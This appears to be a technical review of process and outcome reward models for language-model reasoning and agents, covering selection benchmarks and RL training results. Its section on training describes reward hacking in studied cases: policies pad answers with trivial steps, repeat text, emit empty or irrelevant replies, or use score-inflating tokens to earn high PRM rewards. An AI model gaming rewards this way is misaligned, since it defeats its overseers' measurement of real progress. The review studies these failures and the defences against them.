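In best-of-N selection, the language model writes $N$ complete solutions independently and the system returns the one with the highest score. If each solution is right with probability $p$, at least one of them is right with probability

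$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

For $p = 0.1$ and $N = 16$ this is 81%, which is what a perfect reward model would achieve. Picking at random would succeed only 10% of the time. A larger $N$ also gives a flawed reward model more chances to overrate a wrong solution, so accuracy can fall as $N$ grows.

The standard baseline, majority voting, needs no reward model and returns the most common final answer. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all the solutions that share an answer. Both need answers that a program can compare, so they don't work for written proofs.

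Step-guided search uses the scores while the solution is still being written. In the greedy version, the language model proposes several next steps, the reward model scores them, and the search continues from the highest-scoring one. Beam search keeps several partial solutions instead of one. Either way, the system uses less compute on attempts that are going badly, but it can't return to a good one that it dropped by mistake. In the program repair example, a search guided by the chance of success would probably abandon the attempt after the bad edit, when that chance is 0.2, and never reach the repair, whereas best-of-N would score the finished program.

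*OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) argues that a model of correctness can be the wrong guide for search because it can overlook where an unfinished solution is heading, and a correct step may not lead to a correct answer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* tried best-of-N and a tree search with up to 256 candidates per question, and the gains depended on the search method and on which language model wrote the solutions.

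Step scores can also show where to start revising a solution, which a single score for the whole solution can't. In *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep a finished solution up to its lowest-scoring step and have the language model rewrite the rest. On average over six tests, from mathematics to following instructions, their PRM beat the best competing PRM by 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points with each of five older language models.

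### Grade-school problems

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind made the first full comparison of the two kinds of model in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and a language model with 70 billion parameters. Their outcome-level model (ORM) learned to predict whether each sampled solution reached the right answer. Their step-level model (PRM) learned from 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake. At test time, the language model wrote 96 solutions per question, and the final answer came from a vote weighted by the reward model's scores.

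The researchers measured the share of wrong final answers and, among solutions with right answers, the share with at least one wrong step.

| How the language model learned | How the system chose | Wrong final answer | Right answer, wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Worked solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
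| Final answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |

The ORM and the PRM chose solutions about equally well, even when judged by the quality of the reasoning. The 0.9-point difference in the last column means little, because the ORM's 4.4% would be 0.6% if both annotators had to agree on a mistake and 8.3% if one were enough. Reasoning errors depended much more on how the language model was trained to solve problems. A model trained only on whether its answers were right made far more of them. In one of its solutions, the final answer is correct, but a man who changes his face mask six times a day "goes out 6 face masks every day".

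The ORM's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time, so it had evidently learned to check steps. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it is easier for an ORM to recognize a correct step than to work out the answer, and they warn that this may not hold outside simple mathematics. The two models were also related, because the PRM started as a copy of the ORM to compensate for having few labels.

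In early experiments, choosing after every step instead of among complete solutions raised the final-answer error by 1 to 2%.

### Competition problems

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison at OpenAI in 2023 with harder problems, many more step labels and models based on GPT-4. The language model generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems. The PRM, trained on the human labels in PRM800K, picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, while the ORM did only slightly better than majority voting. The PRM was the most accurate of the three methods at every number of solutions $N$, and its lead grew with $N$. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly when it had more solutions to choose from, which suggests that the search was finding wrong solutions that the ORM scored highly.

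The PRM also did best on 234 questions from recent exams that couldn't have been in the language model's training data. When choosing among 100 solutions per question, it got 72.9% of the questions right, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting. The ORM did better than majority voting on the mathematics contests but worse on the calculus, chemistry and physics exams.

These results don't isolate the effect of step labels, because the reward models had different training data. The ORM learned from 100 random solutions per problem, a set about ten times as large as the PRM's, which consisted mainly of convincing wrong solutions. The ORM's labels also marked a solution as correct whenever its final answer was right, even if the reasoning was bad.

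To remove these differences, Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which the large PRM took the place of the human labellers. They trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions, with between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and varied only the labels:

- the large PRM's verdict on every step up to the first error
- whether the large PRM accepted the whole solution
- whether the final answer was right

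When small reward models chose among 500 solutions, those trained on step verdicts did best at every dataset size. Models trained on whole-solution verdicts did better than those trained on final-answer labels, so part of the outcome-level models' weakness comes from labels that count wrong reasoning as correct when it reaches the right answer. The rest of the gap comes from step verdicts identifying where the first error is.

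The result from Lightman and colleagues is good evidence for step labels when both kinds of label take the same effort to collect. They argue that this is true for human labellers, who have to find the first mistake anyway to decide that a solution is wrong. But with an answer key, outcome labels take almost no effort, so a developer can collect far more of them. In the small experiment, a few step labels and many outcome labels gave similar results. Lightman and colleagues think this explains why the DeepMind comparison ended in a near tie.

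### Tests of finding errors

A reward model can choose a right answer without detecting errors in the reasoning behind it. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests whether models can find the first error in a solution. Twelve open language models wrote solutions to problems from four sets, ranging from grade school to olympiad level. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the earliest mistake in each solution. The test includes 3,400 solutions, and three experts agreed on each.

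The score for each set of problems is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_e\,a_c}{a_e + a_c}$$

where $a_e$ is the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds the exact first error and $a_c$ is the share of flawless solutions that it accepts. A model that accepts everything scores 0. One that finds half the errors and accepts 90% of the flawless solutions scores 64 out of 100.

The annotations also show that, among solutions with right answers, 3.5% contained an error on the grade-school problems, 18.8% on the easier competition problems, and 32.2% and 51.8% on the two olympiad sets.

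PRMs did badly when the test came out. Math-Shepherd's PRM, trained on labels from sampled continuations, averaged 31.5, and the best PRM, trained on PRM800K, averaged 56.5. General language models prompted only to find the error could do better: GPT-4o scored 61.9 and o1-mini 87.9. Zheng and colleagues attribute o1-mini's advantage over PRMs partly to its reasoning before giving a verdict.

*PRMBench* covers more kinds of error. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built it by having GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to introduce particular faults, such as circular reasoning, a missing condition or a contradiction between steps. The test has 6,216 problems and 83,456 labelled steps in nine categories. One category contains only correct alternative solutions, and another counts correct but unnecessary steps as faults. The overall score combines an $F_1$ score for recognizing wrong steps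 with one for recognizing right steps, so a model can't do well by approving or rejecting everything. On *MedPRMBench* (2026), a medical version, one medical PRM caught 83.8% of the wrong steps but scored only 56.1 because it also rejected many correct ones.

When PRMBench was released, people scored 83.8 on it, the best general-purpose model scored 68.8, and the best process reward model (PRM) scored 68.2. Several PRMs approved nearly every step. One accepted 95.5% of the correct steps but rejected only 21.2% of the wrong ones.

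Scores have since risen. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 74.6 on PRMBench and 75.8 on ProcessBench for a 14-billion-parameter model that writes an analysis of every step. The model trained on examples from PRM800K, the source of PRMBench's original solutions, which may have raised its score on that test. The 4-billion-parameter model of Fan and colleagues, from the previous section, scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, still below o1-mini. The commercial models in GPRM's tables for these two tests date from 2024, so the tables don't show how well the strongest current models find errors.

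GPRM evaluates each step using its own earlier evaluations and the steps that follow. Including the later steps cut how often it put the first error in the wrong place from 37.6% to 15.7% of cases, largely because it stopped penalizing detours that turned out to be useful. But it can't score an unfinished solution, so in a guided search the language model has to complete every candidate first. With eight candidates at each of ten steps, an ordinary greedy search generates 80 steps, while completing every candidate takes 8 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 440.

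PRMs that differ greatly in how well they find errors can choose answers about equally well. Song and colleagues had seven PRMs choose among eight solutions and found almost no relation between the PRMs' accuracy and their scores on PRMBench, which tests error-finding (rank correlation −0.05). Math-Shepherd's PRM had the lowest PRMBench score, 47.0, but chose better than Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter PRM, which scored 65.5. The test could have missed a moderate relation, because it included only seven models and their average accuracies all lay between 72.7% and 75.1%.

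### Fourteen subjects

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, compared ORMs and PRMs on multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law, health and history. They built two versions of each kind. The scoring version outputs a number directly. The reasoning version first writes a check $v$ of the solution $x$, then gives a verdict, and its score is the average probability of "Yes" over $M$ such checks:

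$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, v_m)$$

In each comparison, all four reward models started from the same language model. On mathematics, with human step labels from PRM800K, the scoring PRM chose better answers than the scoring ORM, which agrees with Lightman and colleagues' finding. Both reasoning versions did better still, and the reasoning ORM was slightly ahead of the reasoning PRM.

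Across the 14 subjects, the reasoning ORM did best, the reasoning PRM did worst, and the scoring ORM and scoring PRM were about equal. This ranking held for reward models built from three different language models. The reasoning ORM also led on graduate-level science questions from another test. On medical and legal questions, it beat the reasoning PRM when one language model wrote the solutions and tied with it when another did.

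### Why the results differ

The quality of the step labels also changed with the subject. People labelled the steps for mathematics, while a 70-billion-parameter language model labelled those for the 14 subjects. The outcome labels came from an answer key in both cases, so the second comparison was between clean outcome labels and noisy step labels. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of noise by randomly flipping some of the human step labels in PRM800K, and the scoring PRM got much worse. Random flips only roughly imitate a language model's mistakes, which tend to repeat, but the result makes label noise a likely cause.

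One way to avoid noisy step labels is to train step scores on outcomes. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* does this. When choosing among 8, 32 or 64 solutions to competition problems, its PRM had the best average of the PRMs compared.

Longer solutions give a PRM more chances to be wrong. If it rejects 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, and rejecting any step means rejecting the solution, it rejects 18% of error-free ten-step solutions and 64% of error-free fifty-step ones. Lee and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about how the errors vary, the expected squared error in the logarithm of a PRM's score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's stays below a fixed limit. Their measurements only partly support this. The reasoning PRM improved less on majority voting in subjects with longer solutions (a correlation of −0.61), but for the scoring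 PRM the correlation was close to zero (−0.06).

Process reward models (PRMs) whose training treats every step after the first error as wrong tend to reject solutions that recover from a mistake. Lee and colleagues tested this on the 15.3% of ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. PRMs did particularly badly on these, and larger PRMs did worse than smaller ones. The accuracy of outcome reward models (ORMs) dropped when the researchers replaced the earlier steps with steps from other solutions, so the ORMs' scores did not depend only on the final answer.

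Whether the PRMs were wrong to reject these solutions depends on the purpose, since ProcessBench itself counts them as flawed.

The way its training data was filtered may also have hurt the reasoning PRM. The researchers kept a written check only if its verdicts matched the step labels up to the first error. Long solutions often failed this test, so few remained among the 94,156 examples that passed. The reasoning ORM had 171,780 examples. The reasoning PRM gained least in the subjects where the filter had most distorted the mix of solution lengths. Looser filtering and better labels kept more examples but did not correct the mix or improve the results, so it remains unclear how much the filter mattered.

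The rule for combining step scores has little effect on the results. In the 14 subjects, taking the minimum, average, product or last score made only marginal differences. In Lightman and colleagues' experiment, the product gave 78.2% accuracy and the minimum gave 77.6%.

Reasoning before scoring helped the ORM in both settings, but it took much more computation. On the 14 subjects, either scoring model took about 0.0005 seconds per solution, while the reasoning PRM took 0.031 and the reasoning ORM took 0.057, more than 100 times as long as the scoring models. The scoring models therefore tied using equal computation, but the reasoning ORM led using far more, which a developer could instead use to write more solutions. Lee and colleagues recommend a scoring PRM when solutions are short, labels are clean and time is limited, and a reasoning ORM for long solutions or mixed subjects if there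 is enough computation. According to *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026), earlier work on using extra computation to answer questions had fixed in advance how finely to check a solution, and left open how to choose the best level of detail.

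## Do step rewards help in training, and how are they exploited?

A process reward model (PRM) that chooses well among finished solutions can still be a bad training reward. When the PRM is used only for selection, the language model that writes the solutions doesn't change, so a rare PRM error does little harm. Suppose one solution in 10,000 uses a trick that earns a wrong answer a very high score. A set of eight solutions will include the trick less than 0.1% of the time. But a training run of 500 steps with 512 solutions each produces 256,000 solutions, and about 26 would use the trick even if it stayed that rare. It soon stops being rare, because each high reward makes the language model more likely to use it again. Earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

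### Paying for useless steps

In an early demonstration, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024, *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*) used PPO to train a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics. A verifier rewarded correct final answers, and in some runs a learned reward model added its own scores.

| Reward | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
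| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Verifier | 30.6% |
| Verifier and outcome reward model | 30.6% |
| Verifier and PRM | 11.2% |
| Verifier and PRM with Clip | 30.3% |
| Verifier and PRM with Delta | 30.7% |
| Verifier and PRM with both | 31.4% |

The outcome reward model made no difference, probably because the verifier already supplied the true outcome. The PRM severely reduced accuracy, to 11.2% after the first of five passes through the data and lower later on. The model had learned to write more and more short steps, some just a single word or an emoji. In one solution, to a question about the tenth term of a sequence, the rewards added up to 146. In the main experiments, a correct answer earned 5 and a step could earn up to 1, so six useless steps scoring 0.9 each earned more than a correct answer.

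Clip and Delta are two ways of limiting the total. If $r_k$ is the PRM's score after step $k$, Clip replaces it with

$$\min(r_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

where $\eta$ is a threshold. Good steps earn nothing and bad steps lose something, so extra steps can never raise the total. In the program repair example, with scores of 0.8, 0.2, 0.9 and 1 and a threshold of 0.7, the four rewards would be 0, −0.5, 0 and 0.

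Delta gives step $k$ the reward $r_k - r_{k+1}$. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets only the verifier's reward. In the same example the rewards are 0.6, −0.7, 0.9 and 0. The sum of the rewards from any step before the last through the end is that step's own score, however many steps follow. Delta resembles potential-based shaping, but it subtracts the next step's score rather than the previous step's, and the first step's score remains in the total. The policy invariance theorem therefore doesn't cover it.

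Together, the two repairs turned a very harmful reward into a slightly helpful one, which improved on the verifier alone by less than one percentage point. Gao and colleagues found similarly small gains on five other models with up to 7 billion parameters, with one exception on one measure. They also found that a padded solution could still receive a higher total reward than a correct one under a fixed penalty per step, a common remedy for long outputs.

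Repetition is still a problem in newer systems. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques, with a process reward based on how closely they resembled human ones. Late in training, the model repeated the same critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. In response, the researchers had the scoring program check for repeated arguments before measuring similarity.

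### What developers have chosen

The Chinese company DeepSeek used no learned reward model, for outcomes or for steps, on reasoning tasks when it trained its reasoning model (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The team avoided them because it had seen models exploit such rewards in large-scale training, and because retraining the reward model to keep up would have taken a lot of computation and complicated the process. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, the team had tried PRMs early on and also found it hard to define a step in general reasoning or to judge whether a step was correct.

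DeepSeek instead rewarded correct final answers and a required format. With these rewards, an early version of the model improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American school students. Large gains therefore don't require step rewards, although this result doesn't show what step rewards would have added. For general requests, where no program can check the answer, the team used learned preference rewards. It limited them to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

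Training reports from 2026 describe both outcome rewards and step rewards. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) uses only tasks that a program can check, so that noise from a reward model can't dominate training. *QUEST* (2026), which trains agents to do research, gives each attempt one reward and applies it to every part of the attempt. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) adds rewards for separate stages of an agent's work. On one programming task, three successive versions of its model failed and so received identical outcome rewards, but the share of successful stages rose from 2 of 8 to 4 of 7 and then 5 of 6. The next version solved the task. None of the three reports covers a leading commercial model, so they don't show how much such models rely on step rewards.

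### The minimum instead of the sum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the exploitation on adding up step scores. Their method, PURE, judges a solution by its worst step, as many systems do when they use a PRM to choose among finished solutions. If step $w$ has the lowest score in a solution of $n$ steps, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

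Every step up to the worst one shares the blame for it, and later steps get no credit at all. The return also stays within the range of a single score, whereas a sum can grow with every step. To use existing training software, PURE keeps the sum but first changes the scores:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The fraction gives low scores more weight. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score, and the sum becomes the minimum.

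In one example from PURE's training, the model wrote three planning steps and then six solution steps, four of which were wrong. The PRM gave the wrong steps negative scores, and $T$ was 1.

| Step | PRM score | Credit from the sum | Credit from PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, planning | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2, planning | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3, planning | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4, solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
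| 5, solving (wrong) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6, solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7, solving (wrong) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8, solving (wrong) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9, solving (wrong) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Summing the step rewards encourages planning and discourages every step that attempts a solution, including the two correct ones. A model trained this way learned to plan without ever solving the problem. PURE discourages all nine steps, most strongly the first wrong one.

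Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 mathematics problems, using a PRM trained on PRM800K. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks. The runs with both rewards used known answers for only a tenth of the problems.

| Model | Before training | Process rewards | Verifier | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
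| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

On one benchmark, training with process rewards reached the same accuracy as training with the verifier in about 30% as many steps. Most of the lead behind the headline figure of 53.3% comes from a single test of 40 questions. Without that test, the first model averages 46.0% with both rewards and 45.3% with the verifier alone. The other two models still gain about 3.5 points from combining the rewards, so the general finding still holds.

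These figures come from each run's best saved version, so they don't show what happened later. With summed rewards, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy was about 30%, below where it had started. With PURE and no verifier, training collapsed at step 270, by which point the model had learned to give irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. A PRM that reads from left to right scores each step using only the text so far, so its score for a harmless first step can't reflect that nothing follows. In another variant, the baseline subtracted from the rewards penalized solutions with many steps, so the model put everything into one very long step.

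A verifier doesn't prevent every training collapse. When the researchers doubled the weight of the process rewards, one model began producing long, repetitive text that still ended in the right answer. The verifier marked the answers correct, the PRM didn't penalize the repetition, and training collapsed within five updates.

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, explain why a minimum resists padding. If a solution has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar r$, adding $m$ steps with an average of $\bar u$ changes the overall average by

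$$\frac{m}{k+m}(\bar u - \bar r)$$

Adding four steps that each score 0.9 to a four-step solution can raise its average from 0.5 to 0.7, but it can't raise the minimum because the lowest-scoring step is still there. Shihab and Afrin searched for edits that made correct solutions to school-level problems wrong but increased their score from Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM. They found 44 when they averaged the step scores and one when they took the minimum. Taking the minimum doesn't protect against a model that rewrites its weakest step or leaves it out, as PURE's empty answers did.

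### High rewards and almost no correct answers

Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the 2024 AIME, with a PRM's score as the only reward and no verifier. One run used a small PRM from Skywork and scored each solution by its last step. The other used the same Qwen PRM as Shihab and Afrin and scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step.

The paper's abstract reports rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. In the detailed results, the Skywork reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4%. The Qwen reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The policy trained on the Qwen reward answered every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so even the response's weakest step gets a perfect score.

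The Skywork policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To find out how much of its reward came from style, the researchers had a language model reword its solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME without changing the mathematics. The average score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after, but fell to 0.472 when the solutions were reworded. That drop of 0.169 is 43% of the 0.395 gain. The other 57% remained after rewording, but the policy gave so few correct answers that better mathematics can't explain most of it.

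Tests on ordinary solutions would not have predicted this exploitation. When the researchers reworded solutions that no policy had optimized, the scores from the Qwen PRM and a larger Skywork PRM usually changed by less than 0.1. Resistance to a direct attack was also a poor predictor of resistance to exploitation during training. The researchers searched for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of wrong solutions. On eight solutions not used in the search, these tokens raised the small Skywork PRM's average score from 0.305 to 0.924. The same attack lowered the Qwen PRM's average score, yet a policy learned to exploit that PRM within 100 steps of ordinary training.

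The experiment shows that high step scores can be worthless as evidence of progress, but it is a harsh test. A model this small can solve very few AIME problems, so the PRMs had hardly any good solutions to reward. A stronger policy on easier problems might improve for some time before exploiting the PRM, as the PURE runs did.

### Using the scores less

One response is to use step scores only where the verifier provides no training signal, such as when every attempt in a GRPO group fails. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail all eight attempts 85% of the time. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses the PRM only for such groups. If a group contains both successes and failures, the verifier alone determines the reward.

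When every attempt in a group fails, VeriGate gives each step the sum of its own score and all later scores in the attempt, then subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 24.8% with ordinary GRPO to 27.8% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 42.0% to 43.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model. About two-thirds of the smaller model's gain came from a single benchmark. The paper's headline gains of 20% and 12% are averages of relative improvements.

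Using step scores only when every attempt fails matters more than how VeriGate divides credit. Training the smaller model only on the product of its step scores reduced its accuracy to 10.0%. With the restriction, the same product gave 26.7%, close to the full method's accuracy.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that a trick gains nothing if it shifts or scales the scores of every step in a group equally. But the proof doesn't cover a trick that appears in only one or two attempts, which is how a new trick normally starts. Summing the scores also still favours longer attempts. If every step scored 1, the sums would average 5.5 across the steps of a ten-step attempt and 3 across those of a five-step attempt.

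*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the PRM only to find the first wrong step in a failed solution. Among 3,000 failed solutions, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and on average the first 34% of the steps were correct. Ordinary GRPO discourages those correct steps along with the rest. In the new method, every token of a correct solution gets a reward of 1, tokens before the first error in a failed solution get 0.5, and the remaining tokens get 0. The group's average reward is then subtracted. If that average is 0.4, the tokens before the error end up with +0.1 and those from the error onwards with −0.4.

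The researchers also restarted the model from these good openings on problems from the 2025 AIME. On eight of the contest's 30 problems, the model had failed all 32 original attempts but produced a correct solution after restarting. This comparison exaggerates the value of the openings, because restarting allowed up to 1,024 more attempts per problem, with 32 continuations from each of up to 32 openings.

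The training results are better evidence. The method raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks above GRPO's for all three models, from 33.7% to 35.4%, from 36.6% to 38.0% and from 42.9% to 44.8%. Mixing the average PRM score into the reward did worse than GRPO on all three. The method takes only about 10% more time per training step than GRPO.

The model learned to exploit even this limited use of a PRM by splitting its reasoning into many tiny steps, so that more of its text came before the first error. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by withholding the reward from the last part of each good opening, a stretch as long as the question. They acknowledge that this length works in practice but has no deeper justification.

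### Changing what the scores mean

Another response is to build a reward that padding can't raise. Conditional reward modeling, which Zhang and colleagues developed and an earlier section introduced, predicts the chance $h_t$ that a solution first becomes hopeless at step $t$. In training, the step's reward is

$$r_t = \log(1 - h_t)$$

This reward is never above zero, so an extra step can't increase the total. A harmless step with $h_t = 0.01$ gets a reward of about -0.01, while a step with $h_t = 0.5$ gets -0.69. The rewards add up to the logarithm of the predicted chance that the final answer is right.

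The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with several kinds of reward. The table gives averages over six benchmarks.

| Reward | Without a verifier | With a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | – | 43.7% |
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9% | – |
| PURE | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| PRIME, which keeps updating its PRM | – | 44.5% |
| Conditional reward model | 48.5% | 49.7% |

With the ordinary PRM, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell and the text became almost entirely repetitive. The conditional reward model avoided this and beat the verifier alone. It still depended on known answers, because its training labels came from checking sampled continuations against them. The averages are also noisy. On the 2024 AIME, the conditional model scored 43.3% without a verifier and 33.3% with one, a difference of three questions.

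Zhang and colleagues derive the reward from the policy invariance theorem, but the potential at the end of a solution isn't zero. Training therefore still favours solutions that the reward model rates as likely to be right, even when the rating is wrong. A short, empty answer could earn close to the maximum reward of zero if the model failed to give it a low score. Better training of the reward model may reduce such mistakes, since the unsupervised PRM from an earlier section proved harder to exploit than the one trained on human labels.

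### Does outcome training teach step judgement?

If training on final answers also teaches a model to recognize wrong steps, a separate PRM may be unnecessary. In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models to find the first error in solutions from ProcessBench. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.5 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B 83.7, while the best of the trained PRMs, which has 72 billion parameters, scored 78.3.

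This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of outcome training. The reasoning models could write out reasoning before giving a verdict, whereas the PRMs gave scores directly. DeepSeek-R1's training also included example solutions and learned preference rewards.

In a second, more informative experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on final answers alone and tested it along the way. The model got better at finding errors as it got better at solving problems, and on the two easier sets most of the improvement in finding errors came in the first 80 training steps. Some of that early improvement may reflect learning to follow the test's instructions. Fan and colleagues, by contrast, saw no improvement on ProcessBench when they trained a model to solve problems.

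A model's ability to solve a problem is related to its ability to judge solutions to it. DeepSeek-R1 correctly judged 82% of ProcessBench solutions to problems it could solve and 69% of solutions to problems it couldn't. Problem difficulty probably explains part of this difference, because it makes solutions harder both to find and to check.

Models were less reliable at judging their own work. When Feng and colleagues had strong reasoning models choose among their own solutions, accuracy improved, whereas an external PRM often did worse than a majority vote. But on difficult problems, fewer than 10% of the solutions that a model accepted as correct really were. In the preprint's abstract, Feng and colleagues call for more reinforcement learning to fix this, and in the conference version's abstract they also call for combining it with process supervision.

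## What changes when the steps are actions in an environment?

A model solving a mathematics problem in writing only adds text, whereas an agent that repairs software, shops online or searches the web also acts on its environment and receives a result after each action, such as a failed test, a new page or an error message. Zhang describes how this complicates credit assignment. The same action can have different results, because web pages change between visits and requests sometimes time out. Part of the state is hidden, since an agent sees only the database rows it requested and must list a folder to learn what it contains. Some actions, such as sending a payment, can't be undone. Developers also often can't return to an earlier state to try something else, which rules out labelling steps by sampling continuations.

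A correct step is also harder to define, because an action may not be right or wrong in the way that a line of algebra is. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that clicks the wrong button on a website and returns with the back button, having lost almost nothing. Another agent has to post a comment but must first go to the login page, which takes it away from the page with the comment box.

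A good decision can still lead to a bad result. According to Zhang, an agent that gets a bad result may have chosen badly despite having all the information it needed, it may have lacked information that no action could have supplied, or it may have sensibly spent a turn looking for information and found none. Most credit assignment methods don't distinguish between these cases.

### Two worlds with the same log

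Hidden state can make it impossible to tell from a text log whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with an abstract example, which a story about a server makes concrete. A server has stopped responding, and half the time it is stuck while the other half it is merely busy. The log doesn't record which. In every recorded case, the operator restarted a stuck server and waited for a busy one, and the task succeeded. Two different worlds could have produced this log:

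| Server | What happened | Other choice, world 1 | Other choice, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | Restart, success | Waiting would have failed | Waiting would have succeeded |
| Busy | Wait, success | Restarting would have succeeded | Restarting would have failed |

In world 1, restarting always works and waiting works half the time, so restarting raises the chance of success by 0.5 on average. In world 2, restarting lowers it by 0.5. The text, actions and outcomes are identical in both worlds, so no amount of data of the same kind would be enough to tell whether restarting should get positive or negative credit.

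The problem in this example arises because the operator's choice depended on something missing from the log. An agent that acts only on the recorded text and chooses partly at random would sometimes restart a busy server and sometimes wait for a stuck one, so its results would show which choice was better on average. The risk is greatest when a developer learns from the logs of people or systems that knew more than the logs show, or shortens the history before comparing actions.

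A developer can estimate an action's credit by saving the whole state before the action, running each alternative from the saved copy, and continuing each run with the same policy and verifier. Zhang proves that the average difference in outcome is then an unbiased estimate of the action's credit. This is practical for a program in an isolated container, whose files the developer can copy, but not for a live website or a conversation with a customer. Most methods for agents therefore estimate credit without restoring earlier states.

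### Training a model to score turns

AgentPRM, a model by Xi and colleagues, scores each action by its promise, their name for the action value. They also want the scores to reflect progress, the change in promise from one action to the next.

AgentPRM still outputs a single number for each action. Its training loss accounts for progress through a second term, which penalizes errors in the difference between neighbouring scores. In the program repair example, suppose the model scores the states before and after the bad edit as 0.9 and 0.3, when the true values are 0.8 and 0.2. Both scores are too high by 0.1, but the difference is right, so the second term adds no penalty. Scores of 0.7 and 0.3 have errors of the same size but understate the damage by 0.2, so the second term penalizes them. If the model's scores were exact, the second term would add nothing, so its benefit must come from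 changing which errors the model makes.

Xi and colleagues compute training labels by applying generalized advantage estimation to complete recorded trajectories. This avoids restarting the environment from the middle of a trajectory, which sampling continuations would require, but the labels are somewhat biased because they depend partly on the model's current estimates.

The tests used AgentPRM to guide beam search in a simulated shop (WebShop), a grid world (BabyAI) and a crafting game (TextCraft). The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter agent, with a search that kept eight partial trajectories and tried eight actions from each.

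| Reward model | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Promise only | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The progress term made a large difference on two tasks and almost none on BabyAI. With a smaller agent of 0.5 billion parameters, its advantage over promise alone was 2 to 6 points. This kind of search needs an environment that a program can copy or replay, because it follows several actions from the same state. It would be much harder to use on a real shopping site. (An earlier paper, *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), gives the name AgentPRM to a different method.)

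*Web-Shepherd* (2025) breaks the task into milestones instead of estimating a chance of success. A language model uses the user's instruction and the starting web address to write a checklist of subgoals, such as reaching a particular forum. At each turn, a reward model judges the agent's reasoning and proposed action against every item. The agent can use this feedback to revise an action before carrying it out, which is valuable when the action would be hard to undo. The scores depend on the quality of the checklist, though. If it assumes one route through a website, an agent that finds a shorter one may get little credit.

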